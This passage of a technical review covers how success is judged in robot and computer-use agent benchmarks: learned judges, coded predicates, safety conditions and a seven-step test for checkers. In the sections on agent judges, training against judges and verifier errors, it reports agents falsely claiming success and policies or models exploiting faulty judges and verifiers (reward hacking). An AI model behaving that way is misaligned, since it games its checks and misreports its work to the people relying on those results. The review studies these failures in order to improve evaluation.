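Judges did worst when success depended on contact. On recordings of people steering a robot arm through assembly tasks, no model scored above 0.60 and the average was 0.52. In a picture of the whole workspace, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully seated. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore had a model mark the region that shows the outcome, and cropped the video to it. This corrected 223 of Gemini's verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, raising its average from 0.773 to 0.797. Its score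 on assembly rose only from 0.57 to 0.59. A majority vote of the three best models helped even less and roughly tripled the cost.

The labels for the two simulated sources come from the simulators' own predicates, so some of the judges' apparent errors there may be errors in the predicates.

### Do judges lean towards success?

Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning that Gemma wrote before its answers and report a bias towards declaring success when the evidence is ambiguous. In one episode, a toy was left at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's reasoning included the question of whether the toy was inside but no answer to it, and the verdict was success. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl, which was empty. They caution that they read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol.

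Their figures on how much the models' errors overlap allow a rough check of this bias. RoboFAC-7B answers "failure" nearly every time, so almost all its errors are false rejections, and a model that shares many of them must also reject many successes. The overlaps imply that Gemini 3 Flash accepted more than a third of the failures and rejected about a sixth of the successes, while Gemma did roughly the reverse. The bias is therefore clear in Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, but Gemma, whose reasoning they read, seems to reject too much overall. Two judges with nearly equal balanced accuracy can thus bias a benchmark's scores in opposite directions.

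### Judges trained for robots

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate progress from 1 to 5 in 2,831 real-robot episodes, and compared the ratings with human-verified labels. Their model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.665 points on average, slightly better than GPT-5 mini at 0.691. Its training data includes many videos of successful episodes paired with an instruction that the robot did not fulfil.

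Better progress ratings did not lead to better yes-or-no verdicts. *FailBench* includes 100 clips from the RoboReward benchmark, limited to clear successes and failures. On these, RoboReward 8B and the general model it was built from both score 0.71. Across all the sources, the general model scores higher, at 0.675 against 0.619.

Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with rewards from different sources, then tested each resulting policy 20 times per task:

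| Source of the reward | Toy monkey moved onto towel (%) | Drawer opened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5 | 10 |
| Person | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

The robot clearly learned something from the learned reward. The gap between RoboReward and a person is five successes on the first task and two on the second, which could be chance with 20 trials.

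A judge can be more reliable if it has to recognise only one outcome in one scene. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision-language model for each task, using about 1,000 images that took less than ten minutes to collect. After each trial, the model answers a question such as whether the drawer is open, and a second trained policy resets the scene. They evaluated six policies on five tasks, with 50 trials each, and the success rates had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from trials that people ran and scored. They estimate that a day of automatic evaluation takes three minutes of human work, compared with about 16 hours for the same trials by hand.

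The correlation shows that the whole system ranks policies much as people do, but not how often individual verdicts are right. If a judge wrongly passed the same share of every policy's failures, its scores would still correlate perfectly with people's. In the one run that AutoEval analysed trial by trial, 3 of 50 trials were wrongly passed after the robot failed to reset the scene. The task was to put a toy eggplant in a sink, so the eggplant was presumably still in the sink from the previous trial. Du and colleagues require the first clip to show a failure, which should catch this error.

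### Which sensors reveal a false success?

A check can replace exact state with camera images or with the joint measurements that every robot takes. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Aarav Bedi compared the two on a simulated two-armed robot. He varied the objects' positions and friction so that a scripted controller sometimes missed, and kept 500 episodes per task that a simple check on the robot's own sensors had passed. He then tested two detectors of false successes, one using the joint velocities and the other using the object's position and visible area in the final image.

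| Task | False successes found from joint data (%) | From the image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube between the arms | 97 | 99 |
| Inserting a peg | 65 | 94 |

A missed cube changes the load on the arm, which affects how the joints move. A badly seated peg affects their motion much less. On insertion, the joint detector rejected 31 of the 48 false successes in the test set, and the image detector rejected 45. The joint detector also rejected 19 of the 102 true successes, while the image detector rejected one.

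Bedi stresses that the study covers two tasks with a single random seed, in a simulator without sensor noise. The velocity differences are around one part in a thousand, and noise on a real robot would hide them, so he treats 97% and 65% as upper limits. The scripted controller also steers towards the peg's true position, so its joint data contain clues about the outcome that another policy's data might not.

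The 94% is compatible with the poor results on assembly in *FailBench* because Bedi's image detector is more specialised than a vision-language model. It picks out an object by its colour in a clean simulated image, and Bedi trained it on labelled episodes of the same task. An image can contain enough information for a verdict even if a general-purpose judge can't extract it.

### Judges for web and desktop agents

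For software agents, a judge usually reads some combination of screenshots, actions and the final reply. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 attempts by four agents on five web benchmarks. They then compared those labels with the verdicts of 12 judges and of the benchmarks' own rules.

The rules rejected 44% of the attempts that experts had accepted. In one case, the agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the rule required an exact match. The judges instead accepted too many failed attempts. Experts agreed with 83.8% of the rules' success verdicts, a measure called precision, while no judge's precision exceeded 70%. The judges often relied on the agent's own account of what it had done. In one case, an agent opened the wrong product and wrote that it was the right one, and the attempt was judged a success.

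On WebArena, a judge based on GPT-4o and the hand-written rules both reversed the experts' ranking of two agents. Experts judged GPT-4o successful in 42.3% of attempts and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. The rules put Qwen2.5-VL ahead by 29.5% to 25.6%, and the judge did so by 52.6% to 50.0%.

Rules and judges have both improved since then. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a human audit of OSWorld-Verified's scripts on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found no false successes but about 35 false rejections. One script rejected a file called "Mount Huashan.jpg" because it accepted only certain other names for the mountain.

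The Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe, first writes a list of criteria without seeing the attempt. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and checks the agent's claims against them. They compared it with two older judges on one set of attempts labelled by their own experts and another labelled by outside annotators:

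| Judge and underlying model | Failures accepted, own set (%) | Successes rejected, own set (%) | Failures accepted, outside set (%) | Successes rejected, outside set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

The new verifier accepts very few failures, but it rejects nearly a third of successes. Lù and colleagues criticised the rules for the same kind of error. With a newer model, the WebVoyager judge accepted far fewer failures but rejected more successes.

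Rosset and colleagues found that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. But seeing its verdict influenced some of the outside annotators' judgments. The verifier rejected 62% of the attempts they considered successful before seeing its verdict, and 35% of those they considered successful afterwards. About a sixth of their judgments changed, nearly all from success to failure. They may have noticed real mistakes or deferred to the verifier. Rosset and colleagues also disputed 8 of 30 attempts that experts had accepted in *AgentRewardBench*, so some of the rules' apparent false rejections may have been correct.

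Other recent judges vary widely in how often they agree with people. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), people confirmed full success in 475 of 480 attempts that the judge had accepted, and found 25 full successes among 480 that it had rejected. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 87 of 100 attempts. The developers tested each judge on their own tasks, so these results don't show how well either judge would do elsewhere.

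### What happens when a policy trains against a judge?

A policy can learn the wrong behaviour from a learned judge, even one that usually separates success from failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. One group of policies received rewards from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos, and another from the simulator's own measure of task completion.

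| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong drawer opened instead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. On a real arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's signal.

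Robometer looks accurate because most failures are easy to recognise. A randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. If the failure involves opening the wrong drawer, that falls to 54%. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the starting policy:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / β),

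where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose successes score 0.8, wrong-drawer episodes 0.7 and other failures 0.1, with β = 0.5. Starting from shares of 17%, 14% and 69%, training would produce about 37%, 25% and 37%. Wrong-drawer episodes become more common although they score below successes, because they replace failures that score much lower. Measuring only the success rate would show an improvement and miss the problem.

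### Coded rules and learned judges compared

| | Coded rule | Learned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Typical errors | Missing or unstated conditions, bad tolerances, unexpected correct answers | Misread contact, wrong object, trust in the agent's account |
| Cost | Work for each new task, then almost nothing per verdict | Little work per task if general, then a model call per verdict |
| Repeatability | Same verdict from the same recorded state | Can change with the model, prompt and settings |
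| Openness to gaming | Any state that satisfies the rule | Anything that looks or reads like success |

A learned judge's score can change substantially with its settings. In *FailBench*, Gemma scored 0.70 on 100 attempts from one source in the main comparison and 0.80 on the same source in a later run with more deterministic settings. Different models can also disagree often. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two models labelled 150 attempts and disagreed on the verdict or the type of error in 74 of them.

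A coded rule is easier to inspect than a learned judge because anyone who reads the code can see which conditions it tests. A judge's errors may vary more, but in the drawer experiment they were still consistent enough for a policy to exploit.

### Using both

The simplest way to combine them is to use code to check whatever the state records and a judge for the rest. For an airline agent, a database comparison can show whether the right booking changed, while a judge decides whether the reply answers the customer's question. That would help with the earlier case, in which a correct total of $708 failed because the check searched for a different number. The judge still needs the booking data, or it may accept a wrong total that is stated confidently.

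Some questions about text don't need a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used a set of text patterns to classify whether agents had falsely claimed success at the end of failed attempts. The patterns agreed with a person on 91.5% of 200 attempts, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5. The sample favoured the patterns somewhat, because it excluded attempts that they had classified as ambiguous.

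In a robot simulator, the state already contains most of the physical facts, so a judge is more useful for spotting conditions that the rule's author forgot, as the image reviewer in SimAudit does. Using it as a second vote on every episode reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a rule accepts 10% of failures and rejects 5% of successes, a judge gets 20% of each wrong, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to pass an episode cuts accepted failures to 2% but raises rejected successes to 24%. Requiring only one to pass it cuts rejected successes to 1% but raises accepted failures to 28%. Sending disagreements to a person avoids this trade-off, but in this example the rule and judge would disagree on more than a fifth of episodes.

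Simulator state can also improve the judge's input. Luo and colleagues re-rendered each video with any object not named in the instruction returned to its starting position, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Training on Robometer's scores for these videos raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer episodes by only 1.9 points. The method needs no success labels, but it does require the objects' positions and a way to identify which ones the instruction names.

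*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes training a judge to predict a coded rule's verdicts when running the rule again would be too expensive or unsafe. Such a judge can also learn the rule's mistakes, so its agreement with the rule is not independent evidence that either is right.

Requiring both the learned judge and the hand-written check to accept an episode during training makes gaming harder, because the policy has to find behaviour that passes both. This helps little where the two share a weakness. For example, a gripper that stops just above a bell passes RoboTwin's original check, and on camera it may also look as if it has pressed the bell.

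## Should success require more than the right final state?

In one simulated household task, a robot has to put a cereal box on a shelf that also holds fragile objects. A policy can put the box in the right place but push a bottle off the shelf on the way, and a predicate that tests only the box's position still counts the episode as a success. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) argue in *OopsieVerse* that a robot hasn't correctly completed a task if it damages objects or itself in the process.

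The argument against such conditions is that each one can reject a valid solution, as RoboDojo's unstated requirements did. For example, a limit on tilt makes sense for a cup of water but would fail every robot that slides a bottle into a wine rack.

### Conditions on the whole trajectory

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for conditions that involve time, such as "always during this second" or "at some point in the episode". Checking a trajectory against a condition gives both a verdict and a number called the margin, or robustness. The margin is positive if the trajectory satisfies the condition and negative if it doesn't, and its size is the trajectory's distance from the boundary between the two.

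For "within 3 cm of the target for one second", with d(t) as the distance in metres, the margin is

margin = minimum of 0.03 − d(t) over that second.

Two invented placements, measured every quarter of a second, give these values:

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: d(t) | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 | |
| Steady: 0.03 − d(t) | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
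| Slipping: d(t) | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.041 | |
| Slipping: 0.03 − d(t) | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.003 | −0.011 | −0.011 |

The slipping object starts closer to the target, and an any-step rule would pass both placements. Over the full second, the steady object passes with 16 mm to spare and the slipping one fails by 11 mm. A rule that requires the condition to hold for one second would give the same results, but the margin also shows how far each placement was from the limit.

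*Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) gives rules for calculating the margins of longer conditions. "Always" takes the minimum over an interval, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. If the robot may place the object at any time, the margin is the largest value of any one-second window. A robot that drops the object and then places it properly would therefore pass.

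When conditions are combined by taking the smallest margin, the sign of the result correctly shows whether every condition is met, but comparing the sizes of margins in different units, such as 0.016 metres and 5 newtons, is meaningless. To make sizes comparable, *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides each violation by a fixed scale and caps the result at 1. With a force limit of 200 N and a scale of 200 N, a contact of 201 N scores 0.005 and one of 500 N scores 1.

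Temporal conditions can also cover the order of events, which can't be checked from a single state. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) includes a condition that requires a robot that has touched raw food to be sanitised before it grasps ready-to-eat food. *MANIGUARD* (2026) notes that safety tests based on LIBERO mostly check one state at a time, so they have limited support for such rules.

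These conditions can be wrong in the same ways as ordinary predicates. A natural definition of a stable grasp is "once the robot grasps an object, the grasp stays stable until release". Huang and colleagues found that, taken literally, this fails a robot still holding the object correctly when the episode ends, because it never releases the object. It can also pass a robot that lets the object slip out of its gripper, because the slip looks like a release. They replaced this definition with two conditions, one for stability during the grasp and one for whether a drop was a real release.

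### Partial credit for stages

A stage score records how far the robot got, so a robot that grasps an object and then drops it scores higher than one that never reaches it. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) defines stages for eight two-armed tasks. On lifting a tray, three policies never succeeded, but their average progress ranged from 35% to 47%. On packing a box, two policies with almost no successes made no measurable progress in 66% and 58% of episodes, which suggests a problem at the start of the task rather than at the end.

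Stages can also build in assumptions about how a robot should do the task. When lifting a pot, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 52% of episodes but averaged 41% progress. The average would have been at least 52% if every successful episode had completed all the stages, so some must have missed at least one. The robot may have lifted the pot in a way the stages didn't cover, or there may have been a recording fault. A predicate that required every stage would have rejected those successes.

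Wang and colleagues also measured how the robots moved. When packing a box, π0.5 succeeded in 54% of episodes and a smaller policy, ACT, in 48%, a difference well within the sampling error. But π0.5's gripper travelled an average of 4.6 m, compared with 1.7 m for ACT's. Its motion was also about four times as jerky, at 27.6 m/s³ compared with 6.8 m/s³.

That second difference, in jerk, would make a poor success condition. People who steered the robot through the same task averaged 28.2 m/s³, so a limit strict enough to fail π0.5's typical motion would also fail the typical human demonstration. Wang and colleagues attribute the jerkiness of the demonstrations to the small corrections people make when steering a robot by remote control. Path length looks more informative here, since the human average was 1.3 m.

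### How many successes break a safety condition?

Fan and colleagues left the success predicates of LIBERO and RoboCasa365 unchanged and scored safety separately. Their safety conditions limit contact force to 200 N, the movement of objects that aren't part of the task to 5 mm, and the tilt of a carried object to 15 degrees. Other conditions cover slips, the load on the robot's joints and collisions between parts of the arm. Each condition applies only to tasks where it makes sense, so the tilt limit doesn't apply to the wine rack task.

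Of the 18 policies tested on LIBERO, 15 succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, but each of those 15 broke a safety condition in 18% to 28% of episodes. On RoboCasa365, each policy broke a safety condition in 38% to 56% of its successful episodes.

These percentages depend heavily on the limits:

| Limits | LIBERO successes that break a condition (%) | RoboCasa365 successes that break a condition (%) |
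|---|---|---|
| Default | 19.6 | 45.9 |
| Force limit lowered to 100 N | 37.2 | 71.1 |
| Force limit raised to 500 N | 10.5 | 25.5 |
| All main limits relaxed | 2.4 | 19.0 |

The 200 N limit comes from a standard for contact between robots and people, but there are no people in these scenes. Most force violations on LIBERO last only one control step, or 50 milliseconds, and Fan and colleagues caution that the simulator's force peaks are partly artifacts. Counting only violations that last at least two steps lowers the range on RoboCasa365 to between 26% and 46% of successes. But in a small test on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful episodes were also unsafe.

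Huang and colleagues tested seven policies with a different set of conditions. Each policy broke at least one condition in 29% to 42% of its episodes on RoboCasa365 and in 3% to 27% on LIBERO. Failed episodes had more violations per opportunity than successful ones, except in tasks that involve plating and serving food, where the rate was about 0.10 in successful episodes and 0.06 in all episodes. Huang and colleagues conclude that the robots reached the goal through unsafe contact. Some of the violations may come from the tasks themselves, since the contamination is scripted and a robot that gets further has more chances to break the hygiene rule.

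To check the monitor, a person reviewed 100 of its verdicts on human demonstrations and agreed with all 81 that found a violation and all 19 that found none. This is good evidence that the monitor rarely raises false alarms on demonstrations, but 19 cases are too few to show much about how many violations it misses. The review also didn't cover the clumsier episodes that policies produce.

Balaji and colleagues measured damage instead of broken rules. In their benchmark, OopsieBench, every object starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever a force, temperature or amount of liquid exceeds what the object can tolerate. They ran the model GR00T without training it further on these tasks:

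| Task | Completed (%) | Completed without damage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open microwave door | 92 | 4 |
| Turn on stove | 88 | 8 |
| Ignite wood | 60 | 0 |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20 | 20 |

This test counts any damage, while another experiment in the same paper accepts an object whose health stays above 95. Someone also has to set each object's tolerances by hand, so readers shouldn't rely much on the exact gap between the columns.

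A test on a real robot arm suggests that the damage signal is still useful. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations collected without damage feedback and another on a set with the damaging episodes removed. In 20 real trials of each policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 75% with the first to 15% with the second, while completion rates were similar, at 70% and 75%.

### Should an unsafe success count as a failure?

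Some benchmarks already count it as one. According to Fan and colleagues, LIBERO-Safety makes safety part of its success condition. Their own figures show what that would do to scores on RoboCasa365, because subtracting unsafe successes from all successes leaves the safe ones:

| Policy | Success (%) | Safe success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9 | 44.2 |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3 | 37.2 |
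| GR00T N1.6 | 53.6 | 29.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 47.2 | 20.9 |
| π0 | 32.4 | 20.1 |

Scores would fall by roughly half, but these five policies would stay in the same order. Across all nine policies, GR00T N1.5 would move the most, dropping from sixth to eighth. The combined score also wouldn't show why a policy scored badly. A policy that never breaks a safety condition but fails more than half the time could get the same 44.2% as Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

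The combined score would not distinguish between policies on some tasks. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every success by every policy broke at least one condition, so every policy would score zero. This may mean that the limits don't suit the task, or that no policy has learned to do it gently. Reinforcement learning also couldn't learn from a score that is always zero.

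Developers can train on separate safety measures, even though people may well ignore them when leaderboards rank by success. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful episodes that began from the same state, one safe and one unsafe, and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe one. The share of episodes without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, and the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. They could not have trained this preference from success verdicts alone, because both episodes in each pair passed.

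A safety rate also needs to be reported with a success rate, because a robot that does nothing breaks few rules. When Huang and colleagues added a long list of safety instructions to a policy's prompt, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 71.8% to 65.1%, but the success rate dropped from 43.9% to 6.9%.

### Which conditions belong in the predicate?

A workable rule is to require whatever the instruction states or plainly implies, and to report everything else separately. An instruction plainly implies a condition if almost anyone who gave it would say that a robot that didn't meet the condition hadn't done the task. *VABench* (2026) has a similar division. Its main score is the result of RoboTwin's checker, and it separately reports nine aspects of the robot's behaviour that people labelled from recordings.

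Applied to some typical tasks, the rule gives these results:

| Task | Possible condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the egg without crushing it | The egg is intact | Require, because the instruction states it |
| Place the cup on the coaster | The robot has let go of the cup | Require, because "place" implies it |
| Pass a block from one arm to the other | The second arm received the block from the first | Require, because the transfer is the task |
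| Put an object in a drawer | The drawer is closed afterwards | Report separately |
| Turn on the stove | Contact force stays below 200 N | Report separately |

The egg task comes from RobIn Lab's *OopsieBench* task list, and its wording there settles the question. Two other examples match gaps that *WorldFailBench* (2026) points out in RoboTwin. The checker for the block handover tests only where the block ends up, and the checker for putting an object in a cabinet doesn't require the robot to close the drawer. Under this rule, the first gap is a defect if the instruction asks for a handover, and the second is acceptable.

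Damage is harder to classify. If a robot sets a plate on a mat so hard that the plate breaks, most people would say it hadn't done the task. If it nudges a nearby cup by 5 mm, almost nobody would say that. If it sweeps the cup onto the floor, people might reasonably say either that the robot failed or that it placed the plate and did something else wrong. AppWorld counts unwanted changes as failures, but that is easier to justify in software, where an agent can pay one person without touching anyone else's account, than in a crowded cupboard, where a robot can hardly avoid touching other objects.

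*WorldFailBench* gives one of RoboTwin's instructions as "Put all three bottles in the dustbin". This case is also contestable, because the original checker accepts a bottle even if the robot knocked it in. One can argue that "put" implies control, so a bottle that happened to roll in wasn't put there. But a person who only wants the bottles gone has got what they asked for, and a robot that could reliably sweep bottles into a bin would be useful.

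Chen and colleagues' fix makes control part of success by requiring the gripper to have been above the bin just before the bottle entered. It would also reject an accurate toss from the side. If the instruction is to pick up the bottle and drop it in, grasping is required, so knocking the bottle in is a failure. If the instruction is only to "put" the bottle in the bin, a benchmark can keep the position test and also report how many successes involved a controlled release.

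## What tests should a success detector pass before its verdicts count as ground truth?

Even when a designer has chosen the right conditions for a success predicate, the code may test for something else. The seven steps below check for this. The easiest come first, and only the sixth needs people to label episodes.

The example throughout is an invented task with the instruction "put the lid on the pan". The pan's opening is 20 cm across. The lid is 21 cm across and has a bar-shaped handle. The checker ends the episode in success as soon as four conditions hold:

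- the lid's centre is within 3 cm of the pan's centre, measured horizontally;
- the lid is at or above the height of the rim;
- the handle points within 20 degrees of its direction in the demonstrations;
- the last command to the gripper was "open".

### Four steps before any trained policy runs

Step 1 is to write down the intended outcome from the instruction alone, before reading the checker. Here, the lid should rest on the rim the right way up, and the robot should have let go. Comparing this with the code suggests two faults. The checker never tests for contact or for which way up the lid is, and it requires the handle to point in a direction that the instruction doesn't specify. Someone who reads the code first can easily assume that the handle's direction is part of the task.

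It also helps to note which recorded quantity would show whether each requirement was met. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tell their automatic checker-writing system to declare a requirement unchecked if no available evidence can settle it, because otherwise the system may invent a substitute test. Reading produces only suspicions, though, and many of the guesses in SimAudit turned out to be wrong.

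Step 2 is to run the checker on many starting scenes, and then on full episodes with a null agent. If 5 of 500 starting scenes pass because the program that builds them sometimes puts the lid on the pan, those 5 have to be removed. The full episodes are needed because a lid that starts in midair may drop onto the pan by itself. On τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues found that a null agent passes the database comparison on 24 of 146 airline and banking tasks, and that comparison is the only check for 23 of those 24.

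The scripted expert should run at the same stage, as a control, because a correct solution that fails points to a broken set-up. Such failures are common. When Zhang and colleagues ran the reference solutions for 66 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, 22 failed and 10 produced no verdict.

Step 3 is to try partial executions and near misses, which expose missing conditions, proxy signals and loose geometry. A checker can reject a null agent and still fail this test. On 33 other τ²-bench tasks, the checker rejected the null agent but accepted at least one solution with a step removed or a value slightly changed. It rejected only 53% of such near misses on average. For a robot task, the designer can stop the scripted expert partway through and vary the object's final pose.

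Step 4 is to test the detector on valid solutions that differ from the demonstrations, which can reveal that it enforces requirements the instruction doesn't state. A person who has read the instruction but hasn't watched the expert is a good source of such solutions. Learned judges need this test too, and they also need to be run more than once on identical input to check that the verdict stays the same. Zhang and colleagues examined 500 tasks in MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, all graded by one language model. The model rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks and changed its verdict on 72 when it received the same answer twice.

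| Episode in the pan task | Correct verdict | Checker's verdict | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted expert | Success | Success | |
| Null agent, lid on the worktop | Failure | Failure | |
| Null agent, lid already on the pan | Failure | Success | Scene already solved |
| Lid still in the gripper 10 cm above the pan, open command just sent | Failure | Success | Proxy signal |
| Lid upside down on the pan | Failure | Success | Missing condition |
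| Lid on the pan, handle turned sideways | Success | Failure | Unstated requirement |
| Lid slid on from the side | Success | Success | |

The designer can check whether these cases are thorough by deleting one condition at a time from the checker and rerunning every case. If no verdict changes, none of the cases depends on that condition. Here, deleting the horizontal-distance condition changes no verdicts, because in every case the lid is either at the pan or down on the worktop, where the height condition rejects it anyway. Adding a case where the lid rests on a taller pot beside the pan would fill this gap.

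### Three steps with the policies' own episodes

Step 5 is to keep running the simulation after the checker accepts an episode, which catches transient successes. For example, a policy might set the lid down on a spoon that sticks out of the pan, and the lid might slide off half a second after the checker passes the episode. Song and colleagues caught such cases on RoboTwin this way.

A useful test continues each episode twice, once with the policy in control and once with the arm held still after it lets go. A policy trained on episodes that end at success has not been trained on what to do afterwards, so it may knock off a lid that would otherwise have stayed. Comparing the two runs shows whether the placement or the later movement caused the failure.

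Step 6 is to compare the verdicts with people's labels on episodes from the policies that the benchmark will rank. The labellers should see the instruction and the video, but not the verdict or the policy's name. People sometimes change their judgment when they see a verdict, as the annotators who tested the Universal Verifier did. *PROVE* (2026), which introduces a detector for robots that move around while handling objects, describes a blind review of this kind. Its annotators judged 8,677 episodes on which the new detector and the benchmarks' own predicates disagreed, and sided with the predicates in only 397. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), people who compared pairs of robot videos didn't know which policies they were watching, and the order was random.

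The sample should include episodes that the checker rejected. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports that 15.3% of the failure verdicts it examined on five web benchmarks were wrong. In about two thirds of those cases the checker had rejected acceptable work, and in the rest the task itself was broken. Labelling only the episodes that the checker passed would have missed all of these errors. The sample should also be partly random, because reviewing only the episodes on which two detectors disagree can't reveal mistakes that both make.

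In the pan task, suppose the labels show that one policy often leaves the lid 2.5 cm off-centre, with a gap of up to 2 cm on one side. The checker passes these episodes, but the labellers disagree about whether they count as successes. The designer can accept such lids, or change the instruction to "cover the pan with the lid" and tighten the tolerance to 5 mm, the most the lid can shift before a gap opens. This choice could affect how the two policies rank, because the other policy rarely leaves a gap. An error rate measured on the scripted expert's episodes wouldn't have revealed the problem.

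Step 7 is to keep every counterexample as a regression test and rerun the whole set after any change to the checker, the scenes or the physics engine. Passing shows only that the known faults haven't come back. Zhang and colleagues call their own tests necessary but not sufficient, since an agent may produce a solution that nobody thought to test.

### Why a reward needs a stricter test than a ranking

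Wan and colleagues distinguish four uses of a detector: choosing training data, ranking policies, supplying a reward, and acting as a gate that decides whether an action may go ahead while the robot is moving. They ask for good average accuracy when the detector is used to choose data or rank policies, because the episodes come from sources that didn't use its verdicts. When it is used as a reward or a gate, they ask that it have no region of wrong verdicts that a search could find and exploit. A gate also has to answer within milliseconds.

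Suppose one failed episode in 1,000 ends with the lid balanced on the spoon for long enough to pass. When policies are being ranked, this adds at most 0.1 percentage points to a policy's score. During reinforcement learning, the policy would be rewarded for this about 100 times in 100,000 failed episodes, and each reward would make it more likely to happen again.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training a language model raised the share of its answers that a faulty verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run used only 320 sampled answers. But more than half of the answers accepted at the start were wrong, so the model didn't have to discover a rare loophole.

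These uses are less distinct in practice. Researchers who keep the best of many checkpoints are also optimizing against the benchmark's checker, though much more weakly than a training algorithm does. A gate isn't subject to this optimization if the policy never trained against it, but it should still meet a strict standard because one wrong approval can damage the robot.

Wan and colleagues recommend that anyone who presents a detector report nine metrics. The first six are for choosing data and ranking, and the last three are for rewards and gates:

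| Metric | How to obtain it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Number of independent episodes | Count them for each success rate | Lets readers calculate the uncertainty |
| Error rate by type | Count false successes and false rejections separately | One adds failures to the training data, the other discards good examples |
| Type of episode | State whether people, scripts or the tested policy produced the episodes | Error rates differ between types |
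| Agreement with people | Compare verdicts with labels, and two labellers with each other | Measures the labels' reliability as well as the detector's |
| Calibration | Compare each range of scores with the actual success rate in that range | Shows whether a score of 0.8 means 80% success |
| Transfer between robots | Subtract the error on familiar robots from the error on a new one | Shows whether the detector works on other hardware |
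| Gain that transfers | Divide the gain seen by held-out detectors by the gain seen by the training detector | Separates real improvement from exploitation |
| Error over training | Label episodes from the first and last checkpoints in the same way | Shows whether training made the detector less accurate |
| False successes under search | Search for failures that the detector accepts | Shows what a policy could learn to exploit |

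Calibration doesn't apply to a checker that returns only true or false, and transfer between robots matters mainly for learned judges. The other seven tests apply to both kinds of detector. Wan and colleagues give Provael as an example of a tool that already reports its checker's errors. Provael attacks robot policies to provoke unsafe behaviour, and it prints the false-positive rate of its unsafe-region test beside every attack's success rate. On the one policy measured so far, this test flagged 2 of 50 episodes without an attack.

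### Detectors that the policy never trained against

To compute the gain that transfers, researchers score the first and last checkpoints twice. They use the training detector and then a panel of detectors that played no part in training. In the pan task, the panel might be a repaired checker and two vision-language models that decide by majority vote. Suppose each checkpoint runs 100 episodes:

| | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Gain |
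|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes accepted by the training checker | 40 | 85 | 45 |
| Episodes accepted by the panel | 38 | 56 | 18 |

The ratio is 18/45 = 0.4, so the panel confirms 40% of the gain. A negative ratio would mean the panel's score fell while the reward rose.

Wan and colleagues also suggest reporting how many episodes the training detector accepts but the panel rejects at each checkpoint. If the panel rejects 4 of the 40 accepted episodes at the start and 31 of the 85 at the end, the rejected share rises from 10% to 36%, which suggests that the policy learned something that only the training detector accepts.

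A ratio below 1 doesn't prove exploitation, because the panel makes mistakes too. If it misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures, it shrinks every real gain by a fifth. If the training checker correctly measured a gain of 45 points, the panel would measure 36, giving a ratio of 0.8. The ratio is also unstable when the gains are small. If the training score rises from 80 to 82 and the panel's from 78 to 81, the ratio is 1.5 because of a single episode. And if the whole panel accepts a lid that the robot is still holding, the ratio can be 1 even though the gain is false.

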